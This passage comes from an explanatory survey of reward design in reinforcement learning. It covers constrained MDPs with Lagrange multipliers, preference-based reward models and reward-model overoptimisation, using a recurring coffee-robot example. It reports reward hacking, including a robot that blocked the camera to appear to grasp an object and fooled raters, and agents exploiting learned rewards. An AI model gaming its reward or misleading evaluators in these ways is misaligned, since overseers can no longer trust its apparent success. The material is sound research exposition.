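2. The tool samples many sets of weights that could plausibly be what the designer really wants, given that choice.
3. From a large pool of environments, it selects the one where the designer's next answer should narrow these possibilities the most.
4. The designer watches the robot's behaviour there and revises the weights.

He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts, who designed six-term rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. They compared environments chosen by the tool with random ones and with the most crowded ones. Rewards designed with the tool led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The crowded environments tended to be repetitive, while the tool's choices included a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the simulated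 car crashed. Other environments it chose exposed near misses that violated none of the seven criteria. The experts all came from the researchers' own institution, and the driving task was simplified.

The tool assumes that some set of weights works in every environment, so it can't show on its own that none does, but the designer can still use its results in the feasibility test. If the weights that fix a new scene keep breaking an old one, the designer can combine the preferences from both scenes and check whether any weights satisfy them all. The designer can also add a term partway through, and the tool then reinterprets the earlier designs with that term included. The main practical limit is speed, because the tool has to work out the best behaviour for many combinations of weights and environments. This is feasible with a fast planner, but a full reinforcement learning run for each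 combination would take far too long.

Later tools rely on different kinds of input. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses informative environments in which an expert demonstrates the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's preferences to correct a flawed hand-written reward, on the view that a few targeted changes may be enough. In environments based on those of Pan and colleagues, correcting the reward worked substantially better than learning a whole reward from preferences.

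A weighted sum depends only on each term's total, so the program by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues invents two sets of totals that differ in at most two terms and has the user choose the better one. This doesn't require running the environment, so a designer could use it before a robot or simulator exists. However, some invented totals will be physically impossible, and a preference about one of these can make the feasibility test fail even when some weights rank every achievable behaviour correctly.

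## What changes when penalties become constraints?

The engineer who built the coffee robot knows how many spills are acceptable, but a weighted sum gives no direct way to specify that number. With a constraint, the objective becomes to go as fast as possible with at most four spills. The training algorithm then has to find a penalty weight that keeps the robot within the limit.

### Costs, limits and multipliers

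Researchers call the standard setting for reinforcement learning, with its states, actions and reward, a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. In the notation of Roy and colleagues, slightly simplified, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d for every cost C

Here J_R(π) is the average return of policy π, J_C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the limit on that cost.

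Many algorithms fold the limits back into a single objective called the Lagrangian. With one cost, it is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight that can't go below zero. Training searches for the policy that maximizes L while moving λ in whichever direction lowers L. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy can't be the solution. If a policy is inside the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0 and the penalty disappears. With several costs, each has its own multiplier.

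In practice, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Update the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Add η × (average cost − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and reset λ to zero if it goes negative.

With a constraint, the training algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ as an engineer would by hand, raising it after too many spills and lowering it after too few. Since λ usually starts near zero, the agent can also practise early in training before the penalty becomes large, as Knox and colleagues recommended for crash penalties in driving.

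### Four spills on average

Suppose the coffee robot's limit is 4 spills, the step size is 0.1 and the multiplier λ starts at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the robot finds the best of its three behaviours in every round. The Lagrangian is speed − λ × (spills − 4).

| Round | λ | A (fast, 8 spills) | B (moderate, 4 spills) | C (parked) | Robot does | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
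| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | A | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 4 | 1.6 | A | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 3.2 | A | +0.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4 | 4.8 | A | +0.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4 | 6.4 | C | −0.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4 | 4.8 | A | +0.4 |

From the fourth round on, the multiplier alternates between 1.2 and 1.6, and the robot alternates between A and C without ever doing B. A smaller step size would keep the multiplier closer to 1.25, but the robot would still switch between A and C, as it did when the engineer tuned the weight by hand.

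Over those alternating rounds, the robot does as well as the coin toss between A and C, which has better averages than B. Training has therefore solved the problem as written, because the limit applied only to average spills.

The best policy in a constrained process is generally a random one, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain. The usual guarantees for multiplier training cover only a mixture, which means keeping every policy that training produced and picking one at random. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, and any one of them may badly exceed the limit. Engineers usually deploy the final policy instead, according to Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, although it can oscillate and is sensitive to the training settings. For the coffee robot, the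 final policy is A or C, depending on when training stops. (*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) reports the same weakness in constrained training of language models.)

Engineers can reduce the oscillation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the agent breaks its limits if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if the multiplier reacts too aggressively. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one remedy borrowed from control engineering. The basic multiplier update only accumulates past violations, while the modified update also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing.

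Another remedy is to add an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness, so that the policy shifts gradually as the multiplier changes. If the coffee robot makes one choice per run and the bonus has a weight of 1, the multiplier settles at 1.25. The final policy does A on 42% of runs, C on 42% and B on 16%. It averages exactly four spills, so the engineer can deploy it on its own, but it still spills eight cups on about two runs in five.

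*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the multiplier must keep changing after training. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible at a point between them. If both regions are worth less than the middle, the agent spends half its time in the middle, leaving too little time to meet both targets. If a region is worth more than the middle, the agent goes there and stays. If all three are worth the same, every policy ties, including those that miss the targets. The right behaviour is to choose at random between the two available moves at each step, but no fixed weights guarantee that the agent will do this.

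One solution is to make the multiplier part of the state. The agent learns what to do at every value of the multiplier, which keeps changing while the agent is in use. Under standard assumptions, the agent's long-run averages then provably meet every limit. A coffee robot trained this way would meet its spill limit on average by spilling eight cups on one run and staying parked on the next.

### Four spills on every run

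A café that wants no more than four spills on any run needs a different cost, equal to 1 if a run has more than four spills and 0 otherwise, with a limit of zero. The values are now 10 − λ for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, so B has the highest value once λ passes 6. With a step size of 4, the multiplier λ rises from 0 to 4 to 8 and stays there because B's cost is 0. The coin toss no longer helps, since half its runs would have more than four spills.

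The constraint alone did not make B win. The engineer also had to change what the cost measured, as in the earlier repair that penalised only spills beyond the fourth, and the robot again has to keep count.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a stricter method by Sootla and colleagues, in which the state includes the remaining budget. For the coffee robot, the budget would start at four and fall by one with each spill, and the reward would become minus infinity if the budget dropped below zero. This method needs no multiplier, but an infinite penalty is the same no matter how far a run exceeds the limit. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty instead because its guarantees depend on one.

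A limit on every run is also harder to meet than a limit on the average. If someone bumps into the robot, five cups may spill whatever the policy does. A designer may therefore have to allow a small share of bad runs and decide how large that share can be.

### Ubisoft's limits as percentages

Roy and colleagues tried constraints on the video game character whose penalty weights had defeated a search of 343 training runs. Each cost was an indicator, the same kind of 0-or-1 measure as the penalty terms in that search. The average of an indicator is a frequency, so the designers could write each limit as a percentage of steps:

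| Behaviour to limit | Maximum share of steps |
|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy | 1% |

For other kinds of cost, choosing a limit can be as hard as choosing a weight. Roy and colleagues mention one project that first had to train an agent without constraints to find out what range of costs was normal.

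The character learned to navigate while meeting any one of these limits. To test an infeasible limit, the researchers trained the character for 7.5 million steps under a requirement that it never touch the ground, then for another 2.5 million under a feasible limit. The multiplier kept growing during the first phase, the policy updates became larger, and performance collapsed.

The fix was to normalise the multipliers so that they and the weight on the navigation reward add up to 1. This keeps training stable, but it doesn't help the agent meet an impossible limit. A multiplier that keeps rising is still a useful warning that the agent either can't meet the limit or hasn't yet learned how.

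Normalising also causes a problem when several limits are hard to meet at once, because their multipliers leave little weight for the main task. When the researchers imposed all five limits together, the character learned to respect them but not to reach the goal. It had settled into behaviour similar to the coffee robot's parking, and it could not improve its navigation without first breaking some limits.

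Adding a sixth constraint, which required the character to reach the goal in 99% of runs, solved the problem. The multiplier on this constraint could grow like those on the other five, which pushed the character out of its safe but useless behaviour. After 10 million steps of training, the character reached the goal and met the other five constraints. It learned faster when the multiplier applied not only to success but also to the full navigation reward, which gives credit for getting closer to the goal.

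These agents trained for longer than those in the weight search, but the designers could specify the limits they wanted without searching for weights. The method also worked with a second learning algorithm and in a much larger game world with uneven terrain, buildings and pads that throw the character into the air. There it handled four limits in up to 50 million steps, with the required success rate lowered from 99% to 80%.

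In his thesis, Roy recommends constraints as the default way to specify a reward. He acknowledges that training takes longer because the multipliers have to adapt, but found that avoiding several rounds of redesign more than made up for it. He also notes that some requirements can't be expressed as indicators, such as a game character playing "in an entertaining manner", which nobody can measure directly and people judge differently.

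Constraints do not fix a cost that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the character spends two steps of a 100-step run in lava. If it then stands still for another 100 steps, the share falls from 2% to 1% and meets the limit, although the character has touched just as much lava. Similarly, if the designer had required a minimum average speed instead of rewarding speed, the car that parked on a highway ramp to raise the average speed of traffic could still have met the requirement that way. A limit does remove the incentive to go further once the agent has met it, and Roy expects this to reduce exploitation compared with maximising a score indefinitely.

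### Eleven constraints and three weights

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. The earlier legged-robot rewards they reviewed had 6 to 14 terms. Their own reward had three, for following speed commands, saving motor effort and moving smoothly, and they turned the other requirements into 11 constraints.

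Some constraints limit how often an event happens. For example, parts of the robot other than its feet may touch the ground on at most 2.5% of steps. Others limit the average of a physical quantity, such as how fast a foot slides while on the ground. An engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet 10 cm can enter that figure directly, and software can read the motor limits from the robot's description file.

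Kim and colleagues changed only one of the three reward weights, the one on motor effort, when they moved to a new robot. They adjusted several limits to the robot's size and shape, and for the two-legged Atlas they chose the allowed hip angles by watching videos of it walking. They used training logs to set the limits on sliding and unwanted body movement. They still had to choose numbers, but most had units and a physical meaning.

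They did not use multipliers, because they considered multiplier methods sensitive to their settings and often unstable. Their algorithm instead maximises

J_R(π) + (1/t) × Σ log(dₖ − J_Cₖ(π))

The sum is over all the constraints. The logarithm falls steeply as a cost approaches its limit but changes little when the cost is well below it, so each limit acts like a barrier. The parameter t controls how sharp the barriers are.

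This only works for a policy that is already within its limits, which an untrained one usually isn't. So the algorithm loosens each limit to just above the policy's current level, then tightens it as the policy improves. Kim and colleagues used the same two settings for every robot. With those settings, a coffee robot that spills eight cups would start with a limit of 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 8.08 instead of 4. When they made the barriers ten times sharper or loosened the limits ten times as much, the trained robot broke at least one limit.

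To test how well their constraint-based method transfers between robots, Kim and colleagues tuned it and a 12-term reward on Raibo, then applied both to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, without retuning. ANYmal C walked about as well as Raibo had when trained with constraints, but followed commands poorly when trained on the reward alone. On Raibo, the reward-only controller was initially more accurate, but the gap almost disappeared when the constraint-based method used the same formula for rewarding accuracy.

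An engineer teaching a simulated robot to trot might start with a reward for speed and low effort. The robot also has to keep its body from hitting the ground, keep its feet from sliding and follow the right rhythm.

| | Penalty weights | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 9 | 3 |
| Speed reward at the end | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Foot sliding at the end (m/s) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Share of foot contacts out of rhythm | 3% | 2.4% |

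With weights, the engineer tried 1, 100 and 10,000 for the first penalty and had to search again for each of the others. Adding the rhythm penalty increased sliding from 0.09 to 0.12 metres per second. With constraints, adding the rhythm requirement also increased sliding, but it stayed below its limit of 0.1. This was a single demonstration by researchers who favoured constraints, and a more skilled engineer might have needed fewer than nine rounds. The rise in sliding under weights is stronger evidence than the number of rounds, because adding any penalty to a weighted sum can change the balance between the existing ones.

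The controllers also worked on two physical robots. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, Raibo exceeded its allowed joint positions 0.7% of the time, its allowed joint speeds 0.1% of the time and its allowed joint forces 0.2% of the time, all below the 2.5% limit set for each.

### Standing up without a reward

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further by setting the reward to zero and describing the whole task with constraints. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. The constraints were:

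- each leg must end within a thousandth of a radian and a millimetre of its target position
- the robot must not fall over
- its body must not touch the floor
- no hip may turn faster than 2 radians per second
- the body must end up level

The first requirement applies only to the last step, so the robot can move however it likes on the way up. Multipliers balance the requirements during training. The multiplier for falling settled early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The multiplier for staying level rose and then dropped, which left more weight for the other requirements.

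Policies trained on five hand-written rewards all failed to stand up, but one trained on only the first two constraints succeeded. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward would work. The hand-written rewards also differed from the constraints in what they measured, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the multipliers.

The policy trained with all five constraints stood up from all 19 starting poses on the physical robot. In simulation, the body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero. Adding constraints also made the final pose slightly less accurate.

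The choice of algorithm mattered a lot. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used multiplier method, failed on this task, and a second multiplier method learned more slowly than the researchers' own method.

The approach suits tasks with a clear finish. Ishihara and colleagues note that it fits poorly when the goal is to maximise something, such as walking as fast as possible. Without a reward, training doesn't push a robot to go faster once it meets the minimum speed.

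### Ending a run early

Later robot projects often avoid multipliers by ending a training episode early, with some probability, when the robot breaks a limit. The robot loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode. This method, Constraints as Terminations, works with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies it to Bolt, a two-legged robot, with limits on how often each violation may occur.

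*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains that limits in physical units are easier to tune than reward weights. However, many earlier methods train a separate predictor for each cost, which complicates the software and makes training less stable as constraints are added. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by using one neural network to predict all their costs.

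Terminations failed on Tachyon 3 and on a simple pendulum task when the constraint applied only to the last step. This is probably because the agent loses little by ending a run that is about to end anyway.

Other projects keep penalties but reduce the work of weighting them. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adapts the weights on penalty terms during training. *LoComposition* (2026) uses limits to rule out what the robot must not do and an energy term to favor some ways of walking over others, so it doesn't need a long list of terms describing a good gait.

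### Strict priorities

A designer can also rank the objectives instead of weighting them, so that a lower one matters only when policies tie on all the higher ones. But if the designer ranks fewer spills above speed, the coffee robot stays parked, and if speed ranks first, the robot spills eight cups. A strict ranking allows no compromise, so it can't select B either.

Ranking objectives by priority works better when the first priority has a threshold. If the first priority is at most four spills on every run, B and C both meet it, and B ranks higher because it is faster. A constraint on every run gives the same result.

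Multipliers and rankings differ when the limits conflict. Suppose the robot must also arrive within two minutes, and on a crowded day it can't do that without spilling more than four cups. Both multipliers keep rising, and the resulting behaviour may depend on details such as their step sizes. With a ranking, the designer has already chosen between a late delivery and a fifth spill.

*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) uses a related idea from robot control, hierarchical optimisation, which handles requirements in order of priority. Each requirement is met only as far as the higher ones allow. The limits can differ between training and deployment, so an engineer can adjust them without training a new policy.

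Rankings suit requirements that should override everything below them. They are risky for ordinary preferences, because even a tiny improvement in a higher objective justifies any loss in a lower one. If avoiding spills ranked first with no threshold, the robot would deliver no coffee rather than risk a one-in-a-million chance of spilling a cup.

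## What changes when the reward is learned from comparisons?

Some goals, such as making a game character entertaining, are hard to write as constraints, but people can watch two clips and choose the one they prefer. Preference learning fits a reward function, called a reward model, to these choices and then trains the agent on it.

### From choices to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the loop that most later work follows:

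1. The agent acts in its environment, almost at random at first.
2. The system picks two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person chooses the better clip or calls them equal. If they can't compare the two, the system discards the pair.
4. A program adjusts the reward model to predict the choices collected so far.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

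Step 4 uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles chess ratings. If R(A) and R(B) are the predicted total rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives a total reward of 2 to a clip of the coffee robot taking a corner slowly and 1 to a clip of it taking the corner fast. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the slow corner is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%.

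The program then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the slow corner, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If they pick the fast one, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and the program raises the fast clip's reward relative to the slow clip's. If three people in four pick the slow corner, the average loss is lowest when the gap in reward is log 3, or about 1.1, where the predicted probability is 75%. The learned difference in reward is therefore larger when more people agree.

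### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues first tried tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real reward. Seven Atari games took about 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a similar agent trained on the game's score, because people tended to prefer any progress toward passing another car, and their choices worked as reward shaping.

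OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant". These times are only a rough guide, because they come from a single trick and the researchers did the rating themselves.

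The handwritten reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by the sum of 1, 0.3 × height and two smaller terms. Height therefore added to the reward only when the robot was also rotating, whereas a weighted sum would have rewarded it for jumping without turning. The programmers had to work out that interaction, while the raters only had to recognise a good flip. Comparisons are most useful in cases like this, where people can recognise the behaviour but can't easily write down how its parts combine.

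### The form of the reward model still matters

Learning from comparisons changes where the objective comes from, but the reward model may still be a weighted sum. Suppose the engineer always prefers B, the moderate coffee run, to both A (fast, with eight spills) and C (parked), and fits a weight on speed and a penalty for each spill. As the feasibility test showed, no weights with the right signs rank B above both. If the two comparisons appear equally often and neither weight can be negative, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when both weights are zero. The fitted reward then scores all three behaviours equally and predicts every choice at 50%. If negative weights are allowed, the fitted reward again penalises speed and rewards spills, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change either result.

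A neural network that receives the speed and spills for a whole run can score B at 2 and the others at 0, which gives each choice a probability of 88%. A network that receives raw observations can also respond to things nobody listed as terms, such as how close the robot passes to people.

Christiano and colleagues' model adds up predicted rewards for single steps, so the earlier results on Markov rewards still apply unless its input includes enough history. For the coffee robot, a camera pointed at the tray would be enough, since earlier spills stay visible. Christiano and colleagues also mention recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Clip length matters too, because a person can't tell from a two-second clip that a robot spills eight cups per run.

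### Soft-TAC

Cross-entropy can give a lot of influence to comparisons that the reward model cannot fit. Muslimani and colleagues proposed Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the trajectory alignment coefficient, as a replacement. If g is the return of the clip the person preferred minus the return of the other clip, the loss for that pair is

1 − tanh(αg)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, and α sets how steep the rise is. The loss is near 0 when the model is confidently right and near 2 when it is confidently wrong.

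Suppose the model scores the preferred option 3 points below the other, so g = −3. Raising g by a small amount lowers the cross-entropy loss by 0.95 times that amount, so the pair strongly affects the fit. With α = 1, the corresponding figure for Soft-TAC is 0.01, so the pair has almost no effect. Largely ignoring the pair helps when the person made a mistake or the model's terms can't express the preference, but it loses useful information when the person was right and the model could have learned from the pair.

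| Task | Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Existing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Average return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Average return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo | Lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Only the difference in Gran Turismo is statistically significant. For Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues fitted the game's eight weights to the 148 comparisons from their tuning study, and Soft-TAC did about as well as the participants who had tuned by hand using the coefficient. For Reacher and Hopper, they used neural reward models and thousands of comparisons derived from each human rater's ratings. Rewards learned with either loss did much worse than the existing reward on both tasks, so a neural reward model and plenty of data don't guarantee a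 good result.

In the Gran Turismo lap-time test, only the weight on progress along the track was learned. This weight was 1 in the existing reward, 0.5 with cross-entropy and 7 with Soft-TAC. Under cross-entropy, the comparisons the model got wrong cancelled the effect of the ones it got right, and the weight stopped rising.

Soft-TAC learned two driving styles from 118 comparisons by fitting the reward weights on overtaking and collisions. For aggressive driving, it gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and almost removed the collision penalty. For timid driving, it gave overtaking no weight and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The aggressive agents tried to overtake more often and finished higher than the timid ones, but they hit other cars more and spent more time off the track.

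Weight fitting worked here because the reward already had terms for what separates the two styles. The researchers labelled the pairs by lap times and measures such as collisions, so the racing results show that Soft-TAC can recover a known preference, but not how well it would handle people's opinions about driving.

### Accurate predictions and useless robots

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still train a bad agent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task, labelled without error by a known "true" reward. They then measured the models' accuracy on new comparisons of the same kind and trained robots on the learned rewards.

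| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. The model learned to reward a lower signed distance from spoon to mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. In the examples, this was nearly the same as rewarding closeness, but the trained robot moved the spoon toward the patient's head and even behind it. In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin because fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the examples.

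In all three tasks, the learned reward gave these bad policies a higher return than it gave the policies trained on the true reward. By the first test in the diagnosis section, the problem was the reward, not the learning algorithm.

The designer still has to choose the reward model's inputs, much as they would choose reward terms. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. In a separate feeding test, leaving out relevant information about the food cut success from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth while spilling what was on it. In the itch task, the reward model had all the low-level measurements it needed but never learned what counts as scratching. Adding a hand-written input for whether the robot had scratched sharply improved performance.

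A reward model's accuracy also does not predict how fast an agent will improve. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model's scores vary too little across the agent's current behaviour, it can raise the true reward much more slowly than a less accurate model would. For example, a model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly, but the differences are so small that training moves the agent only slowly towards the best one.

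### Optimising a learned reward too hard

Training searches for the outputs that score highest, which may be very different from anything in the comparison data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of continuing that search. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label comparisons between a language model's answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimised the language model against a smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

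They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote d for its square root. The simplest method they tried was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Its gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and the starting policy scores 0. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the small model's score keeps rising. In the formula for reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d, and the gold score again rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

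Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model to about the same extent. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this result alongside Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more. The two results may be compatible, since Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, five times apart, while Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of at least 100.

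Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. If K isn't the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 40%. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. The square root of log M fitted the peak scores very well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model), but log M without the square root did almost as well at 0.990. The exact curve is therefore less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

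Changing the training method doesn't remove over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that it persists with reinforcement learning, with training directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, and with selection among finished answers.

### Raters who disagree or are fooled

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) reports that people who compare language model answers typically agree 60% to 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for disagreement about clips of similar quality, but not for a rater pressing the wrong button when one clip is far better. If the clips' predicted rewards differ by 10 points, one such slip adds about 10 to the cross-entropy loss.

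Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. The same slip then adds only about 3 to the loss. Soft-TAC also limits the effect of slips. Muslimani and colleagues prove that in the limit of very large α, wrong labels don't change the best reward if each pair is more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly and the model can represent a reward that fits all the correct labels.

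Neither remedy works when most raters make the same mistake. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More raters watching the same video would have given the same wrong answer. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

Rater noise can also fail to show up in the usual accuracy figures. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who made random mistakes, paid less attention to the start of a clip or skipped pairs in which both clips were bad. The learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the robots trained on it did much worse.

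### Fresh comparisons during training

When a reward model fails on new behaviour, the most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of that behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Comparisons gathered throughout training would include those rallies, so raters could rank them below better play.

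Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of reward-model retraining on a small language model, again using a larger reward model in place of human judges. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. After one round, pushing the policy far from its starting point drove its true score below zero. After four rounds the score stayed positive, although some over-optimisation remained and most methods gained little after the third round.

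Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, as did restarting each round from the original policy. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model.

In a preliminary test, however, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour 50 times, and the robot still performed poorly even though the reward model predicted choices well.

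### Several reward models at once

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points, and compared three ways to combine their scores. In this invented example, four models agree about the second answer and one overrates it:

| Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |

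The mean favours the second answer because of a single faulty model. The other two rules favour the first.

The researchers also ran tests with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, the mean led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

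An ensemble protects against errors its members don't share. If every clip in the data shows a spoon approaching from the front, all five models may learn to reward the same signed distance, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the learned reward is reliable.

### Limits on how far the policy may drift

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early use of a KL limit to keep a language model close to its pretrained version. The usual form today subtracts a penalty from the learned reward:

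reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

With β = 0.1, making an answer ten times as likely as before costs 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 points.

Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty kept the policy from going past the peak score but didn't raise it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

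The designer must still decide how much drift to allow. Based on their theory, Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, while a looser one risks letting the policy exploit errors in the reward model. They tested the predicted effect of more comparisons by choosing among answers that a fixed language model had already generated, so the rule still needs a test in full reinforcement learning with human raters.

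Staying close to the starting behaviour makes sense for a language model that already writes reasonable answers, but a robot that begins with random movements has no good behaviour to stay close to. Tien and colleagues instead penalised their robots for leaving the range of situations in the comparison data, which included expert runs. They estimated the distance from that range with a second neural network, which the robots also learned to exploit.

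## What changes when the objective comes from demonstrations?

Someone who can do a task can often demonstrate it. The engineer could drive the coffee robot by remote control at the moderate pace they want, record a few runs and let a program learn from them.

The simplest method trains a policy to copy what the engineer did in each recorded state, without using a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would explain the engineer's driving, then trains an agent on that reward. Other methods reward the agent for matching the recorded style of movement while it does a task that the recordings may not contain.

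Copying a demonstration can fail when the situation changes. As Abbeel and Ng point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), a car can't repeat a recorded path on a highway, because the traffic is different each time. A reward still applies in new traffic, so the car can use it to choose a new path.

### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the right weights for following distance, speed, lane changes and everything else that matters. In their method, apprenticeship learning, the designer lists the terms and the demonstrations supply the weights. It assumes that the expert is trying to maximise some weighted sum of those terms. It works like this:

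1. Calculate the expert's average total for each term, with discounting.
2. Start with any policy and calculate its totals in the same way.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin. (The overall size of the weights has a limit, since doubling them would double the margin.)
4. If the margin is close to zero, stop.
5. Otherwise, train a new policy on those weights, calculate its totals and go back to step 3.

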